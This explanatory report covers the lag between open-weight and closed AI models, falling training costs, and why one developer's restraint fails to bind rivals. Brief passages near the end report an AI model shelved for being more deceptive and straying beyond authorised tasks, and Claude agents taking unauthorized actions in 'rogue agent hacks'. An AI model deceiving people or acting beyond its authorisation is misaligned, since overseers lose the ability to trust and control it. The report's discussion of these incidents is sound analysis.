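Most recent estimates put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model gained a catastrophic capability, this lag would suggest how soon anyone could download a similar model. The estimates differ because researchers use different tests and count the months differently.

### How researchers compute the lag

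*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time between an open-weight model's release and the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

Moonshot had caught up in 64 days, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, 29 days later. The lag had therefore grown to 93 days, which measures how dated the best downloadable model had become.

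Neither number measures how much better closed models were on the same day. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. A new record by a closed model immediately widens this gap in ability, but it doesn't change the lag, which depends on when the frontier passed Kimi's score of 337.

The faster AI progresses, the larger the gap in ability that a month of lag represents. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, using METR's data on how long the tasks that models can handle would take a person. The length of task that closed models could handle doubled about every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^(4.4/5.5)) as long as open-weight models could. If the length had doubled every three months, the same lag would have meant tasks about 2.8 times as long. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly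 writes in *On Kimi K3* that open models are fewer months behind than before, but "the months are denser now".

### The estimates side by side

Epoch AI has published two general estimates of the gap, in October 2025 and May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe Epoch's version of the index for hacking. Two government bodies run their own tests. Britain's AISI published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

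| Source | Date | Ability | What the researchers compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | general | index scores since January 2023, averaged over score levels | 3 to 3.5 |
| AISI | most of 2025 | hacking | open-weight models released from January to September | 6 to 10 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | general | DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | general | index scores, averaged over every day since 1 January | 4 |
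| AISI | July 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | general | GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | long tasks | trends in task length | about 4.4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general | Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.1 | 3 (2 at release) |

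An informal analysis of 17 benchmarks, posted on an online forum, found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions.

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of the lag between open-weight models and the frontier is slightly longer than its 2025 estimate, but the difference could come from a change in method. The 2025 estimate measured how long open-weight models took to reach each score. The 2026 estimate measured the lag on every day, so it also included the wait for the next open-weight release. The 2025 estimate also had a wide 90% interval, from 1.1 to 5.3 months.

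The definition of catching up makes a bigger difference. In May 2026, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model's lead was statistically significant. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher would raise the average lag from four months to six.

### Why one model can have several lags

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and people soon disagreed about how far it trailed the frontier. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building web interfaces on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences. A joint government test (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. Raschka puts the gap at 95 days when Kimi K3's weights came out, while Mowshowitz guessed about six months.

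One reason for such disagreements is that public test questions leak into training data, so a model may partly remember the answers. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a public test of software repair and a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. The gap between its score and those of frontier models was much wider on the private test.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
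|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

This difference can change the estimated lag by months. Z.ai said the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 model was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which implies a lag of at most two months. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test, which implies a lag of more than four months.

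Leaked questions probably don't explain the whole difference, because the private test was also harder. A test can't separate models that all score close to 100%, as they did on the school mathematics problems CAISI used, even if the questions never leaked.

A developer can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark without copying its questions. This raises the score more than it improves the model's everyday work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that this is easy to do for public benchmarks. Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their own selection of tests, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. Closed developers can train for benchmarks too, but Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do it more aggressively.

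Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Some testers keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy may perform worse than the original. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developer's published scores.

Long tasks tend to reveal weaknesses that short ones miss. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. AISI then tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had few simulated networks. It also couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking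 skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

Results on office work are similar. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. According to Mantell and Stewart, the open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks, where the closed models did best.

Kimi K3 may have narrowed the gap on long tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found it substantially more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long hacking sessions. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero on one of the firm's sets of long tasks. Closed models first solved some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so later that year.

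### Closed models that nobody outside can test

Developers often finish a model months before they release it, and estimates based on public releases leave out that time. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They also assume that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable 5. Adding 114 days to a measured lag of four months would nearly double the lag.

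The true figure could be smaller, because open-weight developers also take time to release their models. A fair comparison would use the dates when open and closed models finished training, but companies rarely publish them. Some closed models are never released, such as the OpenAI prototype behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. Epoch AI cites unreleased models as one reason its estimate may be too low.

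The best starting date for measuring the lag depends on what the estimate is for. AISI treats the lag as time in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare for similar open-weight ones. A model that stays inside a company doesn't help defenders unless the company shares it or what it finds, so their preparation time starts when they get access. An estimate of how far ahead the leading developers are should instead start when the model first has the capability.

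Developer restraint can therefore make the measured lag misleading. If a company keeps a dangerous model secret and a rival later publishes an equally capable one, the public record will show no lag, and defenders may have had no warning.

### Is the lag shrinking?

Some evidence suggests that the gap is narrowing. AISI's estimates of the gap in hacking fell between 2025 and 2026. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each new kind. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, but 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the first of the current generation of agents. They took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the researchers' tests.

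The forum analysis found instead that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since on both public and private tests. Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, R1 was 130, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

These results are easier to reconcile if the lag moves in cycles. A leading company makes an advance, other companies work out how to reproduce it, and then the leader moves ahead again. The apparent trend then depends heavily on where in the cycle a study begins and ends. Epoch AI found that the gap disappeared for a while in 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B roughly matched the best closed model, before OpenAI's reasoning models reopened it.

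Forecasts based on a short stretch of the data are therefore unreliable. Dborin forecast in *Prediction* that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may instead fall up to nine months behind because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

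### What the lag means for danger

If the lag stays between three and eight months, a catastrophic capability in a public closed model would probably reach open-weight models within a year. But open-weight developers may not reproduce the next advance as quickly as past ones. In July, AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

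By October, GLM-5.3 had come close to the frontier in hacking. Mantell and Stewart report that it scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index, against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, although some scores on the index rest on only a few tests. GLM-5.3 also nearly matched Mythos Preview in the exploit-writing test described earlier. A single dangerous skill can therefore spread sooner than an average over many skills would suggest.

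We also can't tell from the lag whether a capability is catastrophic. GLM-5.3 was about half a year behind the best closed models when it broke into Firefox, and the release of a better closed model doesn't raise the skill needed to break into an unpatched browser. A lead helps only if defenders use the better model to find and fix flaws first, which is possible for software but much harder for biological weapons.

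A model's general lag may also be a poor estimate of its lag in a particular dangerous ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind the frontier on Raschka's general index when its weights came out, but Moonshot had deliberately weakened its hacking ability, so it may have been further behind in hacking. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities, and none of the estimates in the table measures biology separately.

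For an attacker, the practical lag may be shorter than the published one. AISI didn't try particularly hard to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, whereas an attacker could add a better scaffold or train them further. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. Extra attempts are especially useful in hacking, where success is usually obvious.

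## Why does a frontier capability get cheaper to reproduce?

Training a model to a given level of ability costs less every year, because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation. Over time, more developers can therefore afford to reproduce a frontier capability. But costs fall too slowly to explain a lag of only a few months, so the closest followers probably have large budgets, copy the leaders, or both. Heavier copying makes followers more dependent on the leaders to develop new capabilities first.

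### The access and performance effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of this process. A developer spends i dollars on computing. The price and speed of chips determine how many operations, b, the money buys. The quality of the developer's methods determines the performance, p, that it gets from those operations:

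b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

As chips and methods improve, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same budget also buys more performance, so the richest developers can reach levels nobody has reached before, which is the performance effect.

Image recognition is a well-measured example. Training a program to classify a standard set of pictures with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall, or about 3.8-fold a year. Better methods halved the compute needed every nine months, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Together, those trends would lower the price 3.6-fold a year, close to the actual fall.

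Suppose a dangerous capability appears once a model reaches a certain level of performance, and nobody can yet afford to train such a model. As the price falls, the developer with the largest budget reaches that level first, followed by a medium-sized company and eventually an individual. By then the large developer has moved far past that level and may have reached a second dangerous capability.

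The leaders' budgets also grow, which widens their advantage. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A follower whose budget stays flat will still pass each old milestone eventually, but further behind the frontier each time.

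Leading developers usually encounter dangerous capabilities first, but there are exceptions. Some specialised models need very little compute. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A small group could train a dangerous biology model of that size before any large company had seen one like it. Pilz and colleagues also point out that a developer may not notice everything its model can do, so the public could be the first to discover a dangerous capability after the model is released.

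### How fast does the cost fall?

If the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor g each year, a capability that takes C operations to train now will take

C(t) = C / g^t

after t years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that g is about 6. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years.

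An Nvidia H100 chip working at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, the 10^26-operation run would take 25,000 chips nearly four months, while about 700 could finish the smaller run in the same time. If computing power per dollar also doubled over those two years, the price of the run would fall 72-fold.

To get their estimate, Ho and colleagues first placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then had to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of bigger training runs. Meta's Llama models were useful for this because Meta had trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. On average, ability rose by 0.168 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute. The best models were also improving by 0.297 points a year for which extra compute could not account.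 This gives

g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the apparent benefit of extra compute differs between Llama generations. Llama 2 alone implies a g of 4, while Llama 3.1 implies 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the higher figure but had no strong reason to discard it. Their range, including statistical error, is 1 to 50. When they followed the most efficiently trained models instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate was 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

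| Yearly factor g | Place in the estimates | FLOP needed after two years, starting from 10^26 | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bottom of the first range | 10^26 | never |
| 3 | bottom of the second range | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 | first central estimate | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9 | second central estimate | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |
| 50 | top of the first range | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

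At the top of the range, ten chips could do two years from now what 25,000 do today, while at the bottom, better methods would never make the capability cheaper. Neither extreme is likely, but even the gap between 3 and 9 greatly changes how many organisations could afford the run.

The formula also leaves out what a developer spends on failed experiments, data and skilled staff, because it counts only the final training run. A follower who already knows which methods work can skip many of the failed experiments.

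Four months of progress at g = 6 reduces the necessary compute by a factor of only about 1.8. Several recent estimates suggest that the best open-weight developers trail the leader by four months. If they relied on general progress alone, they would still need about 55% of the leader's compute. If they have much less than that, either their methods are better than the leader's or they are reusing some of the leader's work.

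### Small developers save less

The formula assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues say they did not have enough data to test this assumption, and other researchers' experiments suggest it is wrong.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and its statistical fits suggested that the gains hardly depended on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced the improved components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. The components they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other published work that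 the remaining improvements added less than another tenfold. Together, these results imply that small models became less than 100 times more efficient.

Most of the missing gain came from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the design it replaced to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a better one, and its advantage kept growing with scale. The other large gain came from better balancing model size against the amount of training text. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. They extrapolated a long way to get this figure, since their largest model had only 29 million weights.

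Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the idea with invented numbers. A technique might make a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times more efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times more efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which better methods don't help a developer at all if it lacks the compute to use them.

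This weakens the claim that frontier capabilities will soon reach almost everyone. The estimate of a sixfold saving per year comes from frontier models, where new methods save the most compute, so it probably overstates the saving for much smaller training runs. The fall from 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP could then take longer than two years. A university group would benefit least, but a rival company with a third of the leader's compute would get nearly the full saving and could publish its model's weights for everyone else to use.

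### The compute behind Claude

A capability may also take less compute to develop in the first place than outsiders assume. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set performance records. The total includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

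Some outside figures were far higher. Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticised a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 FLOP, saying it was about 100 times below the level of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That would put leading models near 10^27 FLOP.

Outsiders had to guess because companies keep these numbers from their competitors. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them would have some downside for the company, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

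Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI training on the forum LessWrong, explained how his own estimate went wrong in a comment on backslashN's thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A common rule of thumb says that

training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens of training text

where the active weights are those the model uses for each token. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active weights and trained on 120 tokens for each of them. This comes to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He now thinks 450 billion weights and 60 tokens per weight are more likely, which gives about 7 × 10^25. He had worked out the size of the models partly from the profit that Anthropic seemed to make on running them, and he had assumed that the company used its chips more efficiently than it probably does. Because the amount of text grows with the number of weights, an error in the size counts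 twice. These are still one commentator's guesses, and Anthropic has not confirmed them.

Ability is also a poor guide to training compute. In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's internal index of ability rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Anthropic achieved these gains mostly through reinforcement learning. Someone who assumed that a better model must have had a much bigger pretraining run would have overestimated the compute used.

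The disclosure strengthens the argument about spread, but by less than it may seem. It covers only "most" models, and Nesov thinks the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. If the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the methods Anthropic found later in 2026 are three times as efficient, a developer using those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. The figures are also for Anthropic's own training, which it believes is more efficient than its competitors'. A follower that doesn't know Anthropic's methods would need more compute for the same result.

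### What followers can copy

For a long time, followers could read how the leaders built their models. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it for its first GPT model a year later. In 2022, DeepMind published its findings on how to balance model size against the amount of training text. Anyone could therefore read about both of the large gains that Gundlach and colleagues identified. The leaders have since become much more secretive. OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019, but Pilz and colleagues note that it disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

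Distillation lets a follower benefit from a method without knowing it. On hard problems, it can also greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning needs about 1,000 attempts to find one success the model can learn from. A stronger teacher that solves the same problem half the time can supply a correct solution after about two. In the best-documented case, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers in 2026 of large-scale copying.

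That accusation was part of the wider crackdown on distillation that Ahmed describes. A company that hosts its model can close suspicious accounts and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy, but it can't take back the answers a follower has already collected. The crackdown also doesn't stop anyone from using open-weight models as teachers.

Leaked weights give a follower the whole model for free. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta published the weights of the next generation itself that July. Leaked scaffold code would probably help a follower less, since simple scaffolds now do about as well as elaborate ones in most coding experiments.

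People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. A company can forbid its staff to take documents, but they will still remember which experiments failed. Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that job changes had become the main way for efficiency improvements to spread between frontier developers. For example, former OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic released its first Claude model to customers in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4.

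These routes have different consequences if the leaders hold back. Weights and distilled answers give a follower only what an existing model can do, while papers and experienced staff provide ways of making progress that could help the follower build something no leader has built. Papers and staff are slower to use, because the follower still needs the chips to turn an idea into a model.

### What could slow the followers down

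A shortage of chips limits research as well as training. Researchers have to test their ideas, and each test uses compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, a developer with equally good staff but a tenth of the research compute would make progress about 35% as fast (10^−0.45). The exponents are assumptions, so the exact percentage is unreliable, but the formula shows why export controls on chips could slow a follower's development of new methods too. A follower can avoid some of this slowdown by borrowing methods that the leaders have already tested, so secrecy and chip shortages probably slow followers more together than either does alone.

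The rate at which the required compute falls gives a rough estimate of the lag if copying stopped. At g = 6, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's current level after about 15 months, and one with a hundredth after about 31. Both would take longer if the leaders kept their best methods secret or if smaller runs gained less from them. Ahmed warns that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, which looks moderate next to the lag for a developer with very little compute and no help.

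It is harder to predict what would happen if the leaders stopped. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar situation in which models reach a natural limit. By the early 2000s, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, so spending more brought almost no benefit, and developers with small budgets could catch up. A voluntary halt would also hold the leaders' performance steady while costs continued to fall, but unlike a natural limit, it would not prevent followers from going past the leaders' level.

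The followers would still lose a lot. Their teacher models would stop improving, they would have fewer new ideas to borrow, and nobody would show them which expensive approaches were worth trying. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 only after OpenAI had shown with o1 that training a model to reason at length worked. Measured efficiency gains might also shrink if training runs stopped growing, because many methods help only at larger scales.

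Some evidence suggests that followers can make large advances of their own. Moonshot's further training of Kimi K3, for example, made the model much better at hacking within a few months. Outsiders can't tell how much of that gain depended on the outputs or ideas of closed developers. There has also been no clean test, because the leading companies have never all stopped at once.

Progress would most likely slow but not end. If the leaders' research accounts for most of the yearly gain, and g fell from 6 to 2 when they stopped, the 36-fold fall in cost would take just over five years instead of two. If other developers would soon have made the same discoveries independently, g would hardly change and the halt would gain much less time.

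## Why does one developer's restraint not bind the others?

If the leading developers stopped, their followers could keep building stronger models, though more slowly. They probably would, and there are two standard explanations. The first is a race, in which developers who would all prefer to slow down keep going because each would lose by slowing alone. The second is the unilateralist's curse, which can occur without rivalry. When many people can each release something, whoever thinks it safest decides for everyone. OpenAI withheld its largest GPT-2 model in 2019, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Both times, someone else made a similar ability available for public download within about six months.

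### Racing without wanting to

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the position of American developers in July 2026 to a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that both slow down.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises an earlier model of such a race by Armstrong and colleagues. Each competitor chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid a disaster if it wins. Safety takes time, so a careful competitor is more likely to lose to a careless one, and every competitor has a reason to cut back on it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people in a repeated race where risky choices brought faster progress. Participants who fell behind acted less safely,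 although they had far less at stake than a company does.

Carlsmith thinks the prisoner's dilemma may make the problem look harder than it is. He imagines two countries that could each build a superintelligent AI. The risk of human extinction is 50% if the first country builds it, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If neither rushes, the resulting world is also a compromise between what the two countries want.

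Putting values on these outcomes shows what the first country should do. Suppose it values extinction at 0, a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5 and the compromise at 0.75. If both countries rush, suppose each is equally likely to finish first. The first country can then expect these results:

| First country's choice | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 0.675 | 0.20 |
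| Rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Each side's best choice is to do whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable outcomes, so which one occurs depends largely on what each side expects of the other. Carlsmith warns that a country which assumes its rival will rush may bring about the race it fears.

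The result changes if the first country values a world its rival leads at less than about 0.11. Rushing is then better whatever its rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The country would also rush if it thought the danger was small. With a 5% risk of extinction, rushing alone would be worth 0.95, more than it could get by going slowly. As Carlsmith acknowledges, a country with that belief might not even want an agreement for everyone to slow down.

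### The least cautious developer decides

Disagreement about the danger can defeat restraint even when nobody is trying to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for the world. Any of them can take some action, such as publishing a discovery, and each makes an independent estimate of its value. If the action is harmful, it takes only one person who overestimates its value to make it happen. With N people who each have a probability p of making that mistake, the probability that somebody acts is

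P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all of them kept it secret. Then the staff of the magazine The Progressive pieced the mechanism together and published it, because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than publication would.

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If one developer rules out a release, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61%.

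Real developers don't decide independently. They read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they tend to be confident or worried at the same time. They also differ in caution, and they react to each other. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how much these factors matter.

| Assumption | Chance of a release | Chance after one developer holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Ten developers, each with an independent 10% chance | 65% | 61% |
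| Shared evidence: in half of all years each has a 19% chance, in the other half 1% | 49% | 47% |
| One bold developer with a 50% chance and nine cautious ones with 5%; a cautious one holds back | 68% | 67% |
| Ten developers at 10%; the others follow the example and drop to 5% | 65% | 37% |
| Ten developers at 10%; the others see an opening and rise to 15% | 65% | 77% |
| Only two developers, each at 10% | 19% | 10% |

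One developer's withdrawal achieves little by itself unless very few others could do what it declined to do. Its influence on the other developers can matter much more, for better or worse. The assumption about who holds back is probably most realistic in the third row, because the developers who choose restraint are usually those who were least likely to act recklessly.

A pause that needs every developer to join has the same weakness, because any one of them can spoil it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the mathematics is identical when any member of a group can spoil a plan. If ten developers each have an independent 90% chance of joining, there is only a 35% chance that all ten join.

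They suggest that people pool their evidence before acting, let a majority vote or an existing law decide, or demand stronger evidence from themselves when others could also act. One of their examples of success is American microbiologists' 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines DNA from different sources. It held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced safety guidelines. Unlike those microbiologists, who shared a profession and a country, AI developers are commercial rivals based in several countries.

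The curse also applies only to harmful actions. If releasing a model does more good than harm, it helps that one developer can go ahead while the others hesitate. Developers of open-weight models often believe their releases are beneficial on balance.

### How long restraint has lasted

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but released only the smallest of four versions. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it feared people would misuse the larger ones. It released those in stages, ending in November with the largest, which had 1.5 billion weights.

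In June, a student named Connor Leahy announced a copy of OpenAI's model, but he decided not to release it after talking to OpenAI. In August, before OpenAI released the full model, two master's students at Brown University published their own model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Persuading Leahy therefore kept a copy from the public only briefly, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse when it released the full model, so the case doesn't show whether the delay prevented any harm.

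Anthropic had a similar experience with its first commercial model. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe such a new technology was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during that delay, in November 2022.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. Anthropic gave access only to selected users. Less than five months later, without breaking those limits, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Anthropic could restrict access to its own model but not to Z.ai's. The delay was still useful, because Mozilla and others used Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws before a similar model was available to everyone.

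OpenAI showed a different kind of restraint with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks.

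No competitor could undo that decision, because the fault was in GPT-6.1 Astra, which only OpenAI could release. An ability to write exploits, by contrast, can appear in any developer's model. Competitors kept releasing their own models, Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2 in early November.

### From a petition to a delayed training run

By mid-2026 the developers were saying that none of them could slow the race alone. According to Axios, on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating a wider process for deciding what to do.

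On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

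Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. By one tally, 9.8% of staff at Anthropic signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the wording understated the danger. Mowshowitz replied that the vague wording had allowed so many people to sign.

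Both companies then paused some of their work for a while on their own, but neither stopped altogether. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) added that reassigned Anthropic staff had to meet security criteria before returning to their old work.

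Pressure also came from lawmakers. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in early September, those behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

Amodei published his first pacing essay on 12 September. By "pacing" he means taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outside evaluators to confirm it, while training continues. He proposed three steps:

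1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The evaluators matter for the later steps because they could check whether a company was keeping an agreement to slow down. The second step needs other companies to cooperate, and Amodei noted that parts of it would also need government support for legal reasons.

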